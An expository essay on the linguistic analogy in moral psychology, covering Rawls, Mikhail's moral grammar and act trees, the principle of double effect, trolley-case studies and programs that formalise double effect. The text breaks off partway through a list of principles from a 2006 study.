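# Inferring Moral Principles from Judgments as Linguists Infer Grammar

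## The comparison between moral judgment and grammar

According to the linguistic analogy, moral judgments, like judgments about sentences, rest on rules that people use without being able to state them, and researchers can infer the rules from the judgments. For example, English speakers accept "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but reject "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", with "Joe's" as a contraction of "Joe is", and few can say what is wrong with it. The psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman point out in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008) that nobody teaches the rule against this contraction or lists its exceptions, yet young children follow it.

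A linguist begins with the two verdicts and guesses at a rule. The first guess might be that the word "than" forbids the short form, but "Frank is more foolish than Joe's willing to admit" sounds fine, so that guess fails. Hauser and colleagues offer a better one: the short form is too small a unit of sound to stand alone, so another word has to follow it. If so, speakers should also reject "Where Frank's?", and they do. But "I wonder where Frank's today" sounds wrong too, even though a word follows the short form. The linguist might then propose that the short form cannot come just before a gap, meaning a place where the listener has to supply a missing or displaced expression. (In "where Frank is today" the gap comes after "is", where an answer such as "in the garden" would go.) The linguist never needs the speaker's own theory of contraction, and uses the speaker's verdicts as evidence,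 keeping a rule as long as it predicts new verdicts correctly.

Linguists in the generative tradition, which Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, use "grammar" to mean the whole system of such rules in a speaker's mind. This system lets the speaker produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences, and it has little to do with the advice in school textbooks. "Than Joe is" and "than Joe's" form a minimal pair, which is two cases that differ in one feature. If the verdicts on them differ, that feature is probably the reason.

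People's judgments are imperfect evidence of the rules they know. Most people who hear "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed" take it for nonsense. On the usual generative account, the rules of English permit it (the man fed the dog, the dog chased the cat, the cat meowed), but listeners run out of working memory. Linguists therefore distinguish competence, the knowledge of the rules, from performance, what a speaker says or judges on a particular occasion, which also reflects tiredness, mood and audience. Similarly, moral competence is the moral knowledge behind a person's judgments, and moral performance is what the person actually judges or does, which also depends on memory, attention, wording and self-interest.

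People can also use a rule without being able to state it. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a baseball fielder who runs to the spot where a ball will come down. The fielder may know that the ball follows a parabola, but this doesn't help during the game, and the fielder can't put into words the knowledge that does guide the run. In the moral case, operative principles are the ones that produce a person's judgments, and express principles are the ones the person states when asked to explain them. The two may coincide, but the analogy is most useful when they differ.

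Finally, a theory of a person's grammar can meet two standards. It has descriptive adequacy if its principles yield the judgments that the person makes. It has explanatory adequacy if it also explains how a learner could have arrived at those principles, given what the learner started with and experienced.

### From Rawls to a research programme

The political philosopher John Rawls set out the comparison in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He provisionally suggested that moral philosophy tries to describe a capacity people already have. The capacity must be complex, because people are ready to make an endless number and variety of judgments. A list of those judgments would therefore not describe it. A theorist needs a set of principles that would yield the same judgments when combined with a person's beliefs about the circumstances.

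Rawls compared the sense of justice to a speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences. A linguist who wants to characterise that ability looks for principles that "make the same discriminations as the native speaker", and those principles go far beyond anything the speaker could state. Rawls presumed that the same holds for the sense of justice. If so, there is no reason to expect familiar moral maxims to capture it, and the right description may need unfamiliar concepts and even some mathematics.

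Rawls also drew a distinction similar to the one between competence and performance. He held that the evidence for a theory of justice consists of considered judgments, which people make when their moral capacities are least open to distortion. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He noted that ethics might differ from a science such as astronomy in one respect, because people who learn the principles behind their judgments may decide to change the judgments, a process he called reflective equilibrium.

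Rawls was not the first to think of morality as a kind of grammar. An abstract for a seminar at the University of Oslo (2024) lists Adam Smith among adherents of the general idea and cites Robert Nozick's 1968 work as an early treatment of the modern comparison. Rawls did not pursue the comparison, and Hauser and colleagues note that it is missing from *Justice as Fairness*, his late restatement of his theory.

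The philosopher Gilbert Harman took up the comparison in 1977, and in 1999 he suggested that one moral principle, the principle of double effect, might be built into people. The philosopher Susan Dwyer developed the analogy from 1999 onwards, partly because people can hold a firm moral judgment without being able to justify it, which is known as moral dumbfounding. In *Moral dumbfounding and the linguistic analogy* (2009), she argued that the comparison also calls for a distinction between judging an act morally acceptable and judging it morally permissible, and that common ways of studying moral judgment are therefore open to question. The legal scholar John Mikhail wrote his 2000 doctoral thesis on Rawls's analogy and later proposed formal rules for deriving verdicts from descriptions of acts. Marc Hauser popularized the idea in a 2006 book, and with colleagues put moral dilemmas to thousands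 of people over the internet.

The programme opposed the approach of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the study of moral development for much of the twentieth century and traced children's progress largely through the reasons children gave. To Hauser and colleagues, this is like studying contraction by asking a child to explain why "Where Frank's?" is wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kohlberg wanted to know how people reason about morality, and the obvious way to study that is to collect their reasons. But it does identify an assumption that needs evidence, namely that the reasons a person gives for a judgment are what caused it.

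In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail organised the new field around five questions, each with a counterpart in linguistics. The three core questions are what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it; the other two concern its basis in the brain and its evolution. The first must be at least partly answered before the second, because nobody can say how a child acquires a body of knowledge, or whether the child needed innate help, without some account of what the adult ends up knowing. Hauser and colleagues admitted that moral psychology was badly placed to give such an account. Linguists had spent decades cataloguing features such as word order and agreement across the world's languages, but there was no similar catalogue of moral systems.

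### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail relies on two main arguments. In the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, he claims that children know more about right and wrong than their experience could have taught them. His argument for moral grammar is about the mature mind, and in it he makes no claim about what is innate.

The comparison starts from the fact that people can judge new acts, with no obvious upper limit on how many. A mind has finite storage, so it cannot hold a separate verdict for every possible act. It must hold something finite that produces verdicts for new ones. Mikhail concludes that the mind contains a moral grammar, a complex set of rules, concepts and principles that generates mental representations and relates them to one another.

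Finite storage alone does not support that conclusion, because a person might judge new acts by their overall resemblance to remembered ones, without using rules. The argument also requires that verdicts depend on how the parts of an act fit together. Hauser and colleagues compare "John kisses Mary" with "Mary kisses John", where the same words in different roles make different statements. They then imagine a mother who hits her three-year-old son for no reason, and a three-year-old who does the same to his mother. Both acts have the same parts, but the first almost certainly strikes people as forbidden and the second presumably does not. A principle that covers such cases must therefore include roles for an agent, an intention, an action, a recipient and a harm, and specify what fills each role.

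The example is good evidence that moral judgment works on structured descriptions of acts. It is weaker evidence for rules, because resemblance between structured descriptions might produce the same judgments. It also doesn't show whether any of the mechanisms are specific to morality, and Mikhail himself calls the set of rules only "possibly domain-specific".

### Weak and strong versions

The linguistic analogy has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, it guides research by prompting psychologists to ask what principles lie behind mature moral judgments, how people acquire those principles, and what else affects the judgments people give. Morality need not resemble language very closely for the analogy to be useful in this way. According to the strong version, humans have a specialised moral faculty whose workings are largely inaccessible to conscious thought, and whose innate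 principles guide moral learning and limit the moral systems a child could acquire. Universal moral grammar belongs with the strong version. It is the hypothesis that an innate starting state, shared by all humans, shapes every moral grammar, much as Chomsky's universal grammar is supposed to shape every language.

The philosopher Ron Mallon, in a comment published with the chapter by Hauser and colleagues, breaks the strong version into separate claims: that the faculty is specialised for morality, that it is innate, that the whole species shares it, that it operates before a judgment appears, and that it produces the judgment without help from emotion or reasoning. Mallon is inclined to accept that people analyse an action before they judge it, and that the capacity to do so is largely innate, but he sees no evidence for a specialised faculty. Working out who did what, and why, draws on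 general knowledge and an understanding of other minds, and people do it for many actions they have no moral view about. If anything is specific to morality, it would have to be the next step, in which moral principles turn the description of the action into a verdict. Principles can describe this step, but that does not show that a single mechanism carries it out.

This is a serious objection to the strong version, but it does little damage to the project of reconstructing principles. Mallon himself distinguishes two projects. The aim of the external project is to find principles that fit people's judgments and predict new ones, whatever goes on in their heads. The aim of the internal project, which is much more ambitious, is to identify the mechanisms that actually produce the judgments. Hauser and colleagues are engaged in the internal project. Mallon reads Rawls as engaged in the external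 one, since Rawls's best-known device, an imagined agreement on principles in what he called the original position, is hardly a plausible part of anyone's mental processing. A theory could therefore have descriptive adequacy and still fail to state anybody's operative principles.

### The four trolley cases

To apply the linguist's method to morality, a researcher needs moral minimal pairs. In what Mikhail calls the Socratic method, he asks people for their intuitions about a carefully chosen set of real or hypothetical cases, drawn mainly from branches of law such as crime, torts and contracts. The cases that have received the most attention are based on a puzzle that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and someone can save them only by doing something that kills one other person. Four versions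 recur in the literature. The names in brackets are those of the characters in the original web study.

- **Switch** (Denise). A passenger on the trolley can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Footbridge** (Frank). A man on a bridge over the track can stop the trolley only by shoving a large man with a backpack into its path.
- **Loop-means** (Ned). A man beside the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main one. A heavy man is standing there, and the collision with his body will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape.
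- **Loop-side-effect** (Oscar). The switch and the loop are the same, but what will slow the trolley is a heavy object on the side track. A man is standing in front of the object, and the trolley will kill him on the way.

Switch and Footbridge make a poor minimal pair because they differ in several ways. In Switch, someone turns a trolley, which redirects an existing threat. In Footbridge, someone shoves a man, which exposes him to a new threat and uses his body to save the five. If people judge the two acts differently, any of these differences could be responsible.

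The loop cases remove most of the differences. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that redirects an existing threat, killing one person and saving five. But Ned's plan works only if the man is on the side track, whereas Oscar's would work just as well without a victim. The pair thus isolates the distinction central to the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. Even this pair may not be perfectly minimal. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested to Hauser and colleagues that people might imagine the victim jumping clear, which would ruin Ned's plan but be good news in Oscar's case, so the two scenes could also differ in emotional tone.

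Researchers use such stories partly because they are far from ordinary life. Hauser and colleagues argue that the stories share the structure of real problems such as euthanasia and abortion without stirring up people's settled opinions on those subjects, and that an experimenter can change one detail at a time.

### Value learning and the three learners

The gap between operative and express principles also matters to people who build AI systems. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, judgments or words. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, to mean learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. It calls the task of finding out which values matter to a society, how its members rank them and how to combine the rankings "value inference".

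One common reason for learning values instead of writing them down is that people cannot foresee or specify every situation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) starts from this point and recommends eliciting values from human behaviour. The linguistic analogy adds another reason. Even if engineers had unlimited time for interviews, a system containing only the rules people can state would lack any rules they use but cannot state.

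A person may permit the act in Switch because, they say, five lives outweigh one, but forbid the act in Footbridge because killing is wrong. A system that follows only the first rule will permit both acts, and one that follows only the second will forbid both. If a system has both rules, they conflict in each case and it has no way to choose between them, because it lacks whatever led the person to judge the two cases differently.

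An obvious remedy is to train the system on the person's verdicts or choices. This raises the linguist's problem with "Joe's" again, because many rules fit the verdicts so far and some of them will fail on the next case. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one framework of this kind. It relies partly on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The resulting model is utilitarian in form, but it is meant to represent people's decisions even if they reasoned in some other way. This is very close to what Mallon calls the external project. It may be enough for many uses, provided the model still matches people's judgments in situations unlike those it was trained on.

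Machines, children and psychologists have different problems to solve, so claims about one may not apply to the others. A child picks up a moral system from the conduct, praise and punishment they happen to encounter, along with some explicit instruction. The child ends up with a competence but no theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* describes the linguistic counterpart of this task, in which children master many obscure rules by the age of eight or so, solely from exposure to the speech around them.

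A scientist who elicits moral judgments wants a theory, and has better tools for finding one than a child does. The scientist can change one detail of a case at a time, as often as needed, which a child can't do with real incidents. The scientist is also an adult who already has moral judgments, which helps in devising cases but may bias the choice of them. If scientists struggle to state a rule, it doesn't follow that children would struggle to learn it, since linguists have argued for decades over grammatical rules that any eight-year-old follows.

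A machine starts with whatever its designers and earlier training have given it. It may receive more verdicts and more text than a child could get through in a lifetime, and it may store what it learns as explicit principles or as millions of numbers that nobody can read as principles. If it comes to match human judgments, its data were sufficient for a learner of its kind. Children have different data and far less text, so the machine's success would not show that they learn to make moral judgments without innate help. If children do have an innate moral faculty, a machine's designers would still have to build in a substitute or find enough data to do without one.

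## How a described case becomes a moral verdict

A typical trolley story mentions a bridge, a man with a backpack and five people in danger, but not battery, consent or intention. If moral principles concern such things, the listener has to add them before any principle can apply. *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (Mikhail, 2011) proposes a formal model of what the listener adds and how a verdict follows from it.

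The model has two stages. Conversion rules turn the story into a structural description, which Mikhail draws as a branching diagram, or act tree. Deontic rules, which concern what is forbidden, permissible or obligatory, then turn the tree into a verdict. Mikhail follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery. In *Universal moral grammar* Mikhail concentrates on the problem, so his model is mainly a claim about which facts a listener must recover from a story. It leaves open how neurons carry out the process.

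### From the story to the act tree

Demont (2013) lays out the order of the conversion steps in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*. In the Footbridge case, the listener first picks out descriptions of what the agent does, such as shoving the man and stopping the trolley, and puts them in order of time. Mikhail sets the main act at time zero and counts forwards and backwards from there. Touching the man gets a negative time because the agent must touch him before shoving him.

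Listeners next work out the causal structure. "He can stop the trolley by shoving a man into its path" is short for a longer chain of events. The shove makes the man fall, the trolley hits him, and the collision stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Even if the story doesn't mention the collision, listeners infer it from what they know about heavy objects and from the meanings of the verbs, since to shove something is to cause it to move.

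The listener then labels some of the effects as good or bad. A death is a bad effect, and preventing a death is a good one. In the model, the listener assigns intentions only after this, using a presumption of innocence. Unless the story suggests otherwise, the listener assumes that the agent is aiming at the good effects and not at the bad ones. The man on the bridge presumably wants the five to live, so saving them is his end. Whatever he has to bring about to achieve it is a means, and bad effects that contribute nothing to it are side effects. Finally, the listener recognises some of these events as wrongs, such as battery or homicide, and marks them on the tree.

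Demont objects to the presumption of innocence. He argues that if pursuing good and avoiding evil is an innate instinct, then wrongdoers must have a defective instinct and should be treated, yet people punish wrongdoers and are more lenient towards those with cognitive defects. This would be a good objection to a theory of why people do wrong, but the presumption is a rule for interpreting stories. It only has to work as a default, and a listener can drop it on learning that Frank had hated the man with the backpack for years.

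Mikhail's slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), show the finished trees for Footbridge and for a version of Switch in which a bystander throws the switch. The descriptions below put these trees into words, where m, n, o and p are unspecified lengths of time.

| Part of the tree | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch (time 0); turning the train (n) | Touching the man (−m); throwing him (0); causing the train to hit him (n). Each of these is a battery. |
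| End | Preventing the train from killing the five (n) | Preventing the train from killing the five (n + o) |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man, which is a battery (n + o); homicide (n + o + p) | Homicide (n + p) |

In Switch, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it hits the man, so the collision can't be what saves them. In Footbridge, the collision comes first, and the rescue depends on it.

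The homicide is a side effect in both trees. Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, but he doesn't need the man to die, and the plan would work just as well if the man survived the collision. Cases like this are an old difficulty for the principle of double effect. In the 1967 paper that introduced the trolley, Philippa Foot imagined cavers who blow up a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave and then plead that they meant only to get him out of the way, not to kill him. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject the plea, but it is hard to explain why if the principle concerns only deaths. One possible answer, based on Mikhail's trees, is that the harmful contact is a means even if the death is a side effect, and harmful contact without consent is already a wrong.

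### The deontic rules

Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, collects the rules from Mikhail's book. Apart from double effect, there are six.

- The prohibition of battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with a person without that person's consent.
- The prohibition of homicide forbids purposely or knowingly causing a person's death.
- The self-preservation principle settles what to assume about consent when a story doesn't mention it. If a harmful contact with a person necessitates killing that person, he or she would not consent to it.
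- The moral calculus of risk ranks bad effects. Death is worst, then bodily harm, then the destruction of something valuable. Harms of one kind add up, so five deaths are worse than one, and comparisons between kinds also take account of how likely each harm is.
- The rescue principle forbids failing to rescue a person in danger, but it ranks below other principles, including the prohibitions of battery and homicide. Nobody has to commit either wrong in order to carry out a rescue.
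- The residual permission principle, which Mikhail also calls the principle of natural liberty, makes every act permissible unless it has one of the features that the grammar forbids.

The principle of double effect applies to an otherwise prohibited act, such as a battery or a homicide, that has both good and bad effects. Such an act may be permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The agent does not directly intend the prohibited act itself.
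2. The agent directly intends the good effects and does not directly intend the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad effects.
4. No morally preferable alternative is available.

An agent directly intends something only by aiming at it as an end or a means; foreseeing it is not enough. The battery rule is broader because it also covers contact that the agent knowingly causes, and the model depends on this difference. Turning the trolley onto a man is a battery even though the agent does not aim to hit him, so the act in Switch needs a justification, as the act in Footbridge does.

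Mikhail's account of how risks are weighed draws on the American jurist Henry Terry, who in 1915 listed five variables that decide whether a risk is reasonable. They are the likelihood of the harm, the value of what is at risk, the value of what the agent hopes to secure, the likelihood that the conduct will secure it, and the likelihood of losing it without that conduct. In trolley stories, all the likelihoods are at or near certainty, so all that remains is to compare one life with five.

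In Switch, the passenger knowingly causes the trolley to hit and kill a man. The self-preservation principle implies that the man would not consent, so the act is both a battery and a homicide, and it is forbidden unless double effect justifies it. The passenger aims to turn the trolley and save the five, and hitting the man is a side effect, so the first two conditions hold. Five lives outweigh one, and the only alternative in the story is to let the five die. The act therefore meets every condition, and the verdict is "permissible".

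In Footbridge the numbers and the alternative are the same. But touching the man, throwing him and causing the train to hit him are all batteries, and all are means. The act fails the first condition, so the verdict is "impermissible". The rescue principle ranks below the prohibition of battery, so it doesn't change this verdict. Frank may leave the man alone and let the five die.

The trees for the two loop cases have the same end, and the homicide is a side effect in both. They differ in the position of "causing the train to hit the man", which is labeled as battery. In Ned's tree, this node is one of the means, between turning the train and saving the five. In Oscar's tree, it is on the side branch, and "causing the train to hit the object", which no rule forbids, takes its place among the means. By the same reasoning as before, Ned's act is impermissible and Oscar's is permissible. Many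 people judge the two cases differently, though the gap is narrower than between Switch and Footbridge.

Oscar's case also shows that the order of events does not determine what counts as a means. The man is standing in front of the object, so the train hits him before it stops, as in Ned's case. To put the collision on the side branch, a listener must realise that the five would have escaped even if the man had not been there. A story can easily leave this unclear, and a listener who misses it will build Ned's tree and give Ned's verdict while applying every deontic rule correctly.

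### Where the rules come from

Mikhail took his definition of battery from Anglo-American law, and Demont asks how ordinary people could come to know it. If the concept is innate, it is hard to imagine evidence that a small child tacitly grasps a definition that mentions express, implied or hypothetical consent. If children acquire the concept, somebody has to explain how.

Mikhail has since revised his definition of battery, which makes the question easier. In his early work he followed the jurist William Prosser, who summarised battery as unpermitted, unprivileged contact with a person. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) calls this incomplete because it omits harm and does not say that the contact must result from a voluntary act rather than an omission. His newer definition of harmful battery has five elements: an act, an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, a harmful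 contact, a lack of consent, and a lack of privilege (a legal justification such as self-defence).

The American Law Institute published two summaries of tort law that differ on these elements. The earlier one includes all five in the definition. The 1965 one includes only the act, the intention and the contact, and treats consent and privilege as defences. Mikhail thinks the mind may make a similar division. Some other animals might share the three-part core, while the defences might be uniquely human.

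Infants and animals could then have something like the battery rule without any idea of hypothetical consent, and a child could learn later which contacts are excusable. This is still a conjecture, though Mikhail finds it plausible, and it doesn't answer Demont's question about the defences, which are the hard part. But it gives researchers a hypothesis they could test on toddlers, in place of the implausible idea that a toddler knows a paragraph of tort law.

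### When the rules conflict or run out

The deontic rules work by deduction. Under each rule, an act has a certain status if and only if it has certain features, so an act found to have those features has that status. According to Schwind, Mikhail compares the theorist to an engineer designing a machine that computes moral judgments. Mikhail also arranges trolley cases in a "periodic table" by features such as whether a homicide is an end, a means or a side effect.

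The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman tested the scheme with a case in which killing one person is necessary to save a very large number. Many people would permit the killing, but double effect forbids it however many lives are at stake, because the killing is a means of saving them. Zimmerman proposed giving the rules a comparative form, so that people could weigh them against other considerations. Mikhail replied that such cases are special exceptions that the theorist should write into the principle.

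Schwind objects to this reply because most everyday choices involve more than one obligation, and the strength of each varies with the circumstances. If every combination needs its own exception, the moral grammar will have too many rules for any brain to store, like a grammar with a separate rule for almost every sentence. He concludes that Mikhail must give up at least one of three claims: that moral judgment is deductive, that the rules fit in a human head, or that they cover all moral judgments. Schwind would give up the first. In his version, rules determine which considerations count for or against an act, and the person then weighs them using judgment that no rule fixes in advance.

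The dilemma is less severe than Schwind makes it. An exception such as "unless the act saves more than a thousand times as many people as it kills" is one short clause, and it covers endlessly many cases. A formula that assigned weights to considerations and added them up would also be finite. Besides, whatever does the weighing in Schwind's version has to fit in the same brain. His argument does show that Mikhail's evidence can't settle the matter, because Mikhail chose cases in which a single principle determines the answer. Those cases can show which features people respond to, but not how people combine features that favor opposite verdicts.

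The rules also leave out large parts of morality. Schwind compares them with the duties listed by W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, and finds that Mikhail's list has no rules about keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude or improving oneself. Neither Ross nor Mikhail claimed that his list was complete, and trolley stories contain no promises. But the residual permission principle makes the gap awkward. Breaking a promise is neither battery nor homicide, and it is not usually a failure to rescue, so the rules as they stand would classify it as permissible.

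### Do people build these trees?

The analysis so far depends on the tree, and a theorist who can draw it freely can get almost any verdict. Moving one battery label from the means to the side branch is enough to change the verdict. The model therefore needs evidence of how people represent an act other than their verdicts on it.

Judgments about English sentences are a possible source of evidence for these trees. People use "by" and "in order to" to connect the parts of an action. They clearly accept "Frank stopped the train by throwing the man" but not "Frank threw the man by stopping the train". If the tree for Switch is right, people should also reject "the passenger caused the trolley to hit the man in order to save the five", because hitting him did nothing to save them. They should accept the matching sentence about Footbridge.

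*The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) turned this into a method. A theorist draws an act tree, derives from it which sentences people should accept, and then asks people whether they accept them. In the first of six studies, people's answers about two classic dilemmas supported the trees the researchers had drawn in advance. The trees had not predicted some of the answers, however, and the next three studies looked for explanations. The fifth study applied the method to a less familiar case to show how it could settle a dispute about what people have in mind. In the sixth, Levine and colleagues argued that the method captures people's representations better than a rival approach.

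A 2015 experiment had given a less encouraging result. Psychologists presented people with dilemmas known to bring out the principle of double effect and asked for moral judgments. They also used "by" and "in order to" questions to find out how the same people understood the causes and intentions. If the tree produces the verdict, the answers should have tracked the moral judgments, but they did not do so in the way the theory predicted. The experimenters still thought the linguistic analogy was a rich framework, but concluded that the procedures for testing it needed revision.

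The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. Most people may represent Switch and Footbridge roughly as Mikhail draws them, as the 2018 results suggest, while something else determines whether a given person calls the act permissible. A defender could also object that the sentences are a poor test of these representations. Mikhail holds that the trees are unconscious, and a person's feeling for "in order to" may depend on emphasis or on what the sentence seems to imply about the agent's character. That objection is reasonable against any single test, but the 2018 studies also rely on linguistic probes, so a defender who rejects such probes when the results are unfavorable has to give up the supporting evidence too. For now, there is fair evidence that people represent actions in something like tree form, but much weaker evidence that the trees produce their verdicts.

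### Is the structure moral?

Another objection is that the trees, even if people build them, have little to do with morality. Like Mallon, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that the combinatorial structure belongs to the perception of action in general. Prinz also thinks that moral judgments consist largely of emotions. If so, a listener could analyse an action, react to it emotionally, and reach different verdicts on "mother hits child" and "child hits mother" without any moral rules.

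Defenders can accept much of this. Understanding a sentence also depends on hearing and memory, which are not specific to language, and linguists still find grammar worth studying. In Mikhail's model, the steps that look distinctively moral are labelling effects as good or bad and recognising some events as battery or homicide. The order of the steps also supports the defenders, because the listener labels the effects before assigning intentions and uses the labels to assign them. If Mikhail is right, moral evaluation begins before the analysis of the action is complete.

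The order itself needs evidence, however. Because most people would want to save the five, a listener might assume that Frank does too. This ordinary mind-reading requires no view about what is good.

### Programming the rules

Several people have tried to build the machine that Mikhail's comparison with an engineer suggests. Swartz's *Silicon at the Switch* offers a computational moral grammar for trolley problems. The most developed programs come from machine ethics researchers who formalise double effect directly, without Mikhail's conversion rules.

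Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that can express what an agent believes, knows and intends, as well as what happens at each moment. Their program tries to prove that an action satisfies four requirements. The action must not be forbidden in itself, its net benefit must exceed some threshold, the agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones, and no bad effect may serve as a means to a good one. In simulated trolley cases, the program showed that throwing the switch met the requirements, while pushing a man onto the track did not.

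Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel used a simpler method in *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots* (2017). They describe a situation with true-or-false variables, equations for which events cause which others, a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is, and a list of what the agent intends. A program then checks the conditions of double effect one by one. Lindner and Nebel later worked with Robert Mattmüller on plans of several steps, using a test for means that is easy to apply by hand. The test removes the harmful effect from the plan and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. In Ned's case, removing the collision with the man lets the train run on into the five, so the collision is a means. In Oscar's case, the heavy object still stops the train, so the collision is a side effect.

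Both formalisations differ importantly from Mikhail's version, which uses double effect to justify acts that are already wrong on their face. Like the traditional doctrine, the programs require the act to be acceptable in itself before its effects are considered. The programmer therefore has to choose how to describe the act, because "throwing a switch" passes and "killing a man with a trolley" presumably does not, although in Switch they are the same event.

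Demont argued that a computational theory can't guarantee a verdict wherever a rational person would have one, because no general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary computation will ever finish. This objection doesn't affect a procedure with a fixed number of steps, such as checking a short list of true-or-false variables. But it is a real limitation for Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, because their logic is expressive enough to describe what agents believe about one another's intentions, and a search for a proof in such a logic may run forever.

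A greater limitation is that the programmer has to interpret the case before either program starts. The programmer reads the story, decides which events to include, works out what causes what, gives each outcome a value, and lists the available actions. In the system by Lindner and colleagues, the programmer also writes down what the agent intends. These tasks include most of what makes the trolley cases hard, and Mikhail assigned them to the conversion rules.

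Small choices in encoding a case can reverse the verdict. Suppose a programmer encoding Footbridge gives a negative value to the man's death but none to the collision, which seems natural, since people object to the death. When the program removes the death, the five still survive, because the man's body stops the train whether or not he lives. The program therefore classifies the death as a side effect and permits the shove. To get the usual answer, the programmer has to know in advance that the harmful contact matters separately, which was the point of Mikhail's battery rule. A language model could now write such an encoding from the story in seconds, but it would be replacing the conversion rules with a method that nobody has written down.

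## What judgments about trolley cases show

If Mikhail's rules are descriptively adequate, people's judgments of the four trolley cases should match the rules' verdicts. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-authored, tested this online with far more people than earlier studies had used.

### The web study

Between September 2003 and January 2004, visitors to a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test each read four short scenarios and said whether it was morally permissible to act. Three were dilemmas, and the fourth was a control question with an obvious answer, such as whether a doctor may give a dying patient a drug that will cure him and is in unlimited supply. The researchers left out the 2.7% who failed the control, along with six people who answered a trolley case in under four seconds.

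About 5,000 people from 120 countries judged the trolley cases. Most came from English-speaking countries, and Americans made up more than four-fifths of the sample for Switch and Footbridge. Thinking about one dilemma can change how a person answers the next, so the researchers compared only people's answers to the first dilemma they saw. Each row of the table therefore describes a different set of people.

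| Case | Harm to the one | Verdict of Mikhail's rules | Called acting permissible | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | Permissible | 89% | 87–91% |
| Footbridge | Means | Impermissible | 11% | 9–13% |
| Loop-means | Means | Impermissible | 56% | 53–59% |
| Loop-side-effect | Side effect | Permissible | 72% | 69–74% |

In their 2008 chapter, Hauser and colleagues report 55% for Loop-means. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had fabricated or falsified data in research on monkeys, but its findings did not concern the web studies of moral judgment.

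Both differences were in the same direction in every demographic group large enough to test. For Switch and Footbridge, 22 people were enough, so the researchers could compare nationalities, ethnic groups, religions, ages and levels of education. The difference between the loop cases is much smaller, so a reliable test needed 391 people. Only one nationality, American, and one ethnic group, white, had that many respondents.

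### How much double effect explains

Switch and Footbridge are 78 percentage points apart, and the loop cases are 16 points apart (17 with the 2008 chapter's figure). Cohen's d, another common measure, expresses such differences in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the chapter, d is 2.07 for Switch and Footbridge and 0.32 for the loop cases.

This is a problem for the claim that double effect explains the pattern. The loop cases isolate the distinction between means and side effect. If that distinction were responsible for the whole gap between Switch and Footbridge, the gap between the loop cases should be similar, but it is about a fifth as large. Most of the difference between Switch and Footbridge must therefore come from something else, or from double effect interacting with another factor.

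Double effect also can't account for the gaps between cases from different pairs. In both Footbridge and Loop-means, a man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, yet the two cases are 45 points apart. Switch and Loop-side-effect, where the death is a side effect, are 17 points apart, as large a gap as the one double effect is supposed to explain. These comparisons are less controlled, because the stories differ in wording and only the loop cases came with a diagram.

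Loop-means is the hardest case for Mikhail's rules, since they forbid Ned to throw the switch and a majority of respondents judged it permissible. A defender could say that some people misread the story and so built the wrong act tree. This may well have happened, but the defender needs evidence other than the verdict. Otherwise, the defender could dismiss any conflicting result in the same way.

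The loop gap is nevertheless real, since chance is very unlikely to produce a 16-point difference among 2,612 people. The gap also counts against any theory in which people object only to harming someone up close, because Ned and Oscar both only throw a switch.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that their respondents "as a group" use the principle of double effect, but this leaves open how individuals use it. Perhaps one person in six applies the principle strictly and the rest ignore it, which would suggest that people have different moral grammars. Or perhaps most people give it a little weight, enough to change the judgment only of those who were nearly undecided. That would suggest that double effect is one consideration among several rather than a rule that settles the verdict. Percentages from people who each judged one case can't distinguish these possibilities.

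The figures also hint that education matters. Hauser and colleagues argue that if people applied double effect consciously, those who had studied moral philosophy should use it more, and they report no significant difference. But that test relied on the few people who judged the two loop cases differently in a single session. In the larger first-dilemma data, the loop gap was 25 points among people who had studied moral philosophy and 13 points among those who had not. This is only one comparison among many, but the difference is in the direction expected if people apply double effect consciously.

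### Action, intention and contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated some of the differences that Switch and Footbridge run together. They tested three principles:

- **Action:** harm caused by an action is worse than the same harm caused by an omission.
- **Intention:** harm intended as a means is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
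- **Contact:** harm caused by physical contact with the victim is worse than the same harm caused without it.

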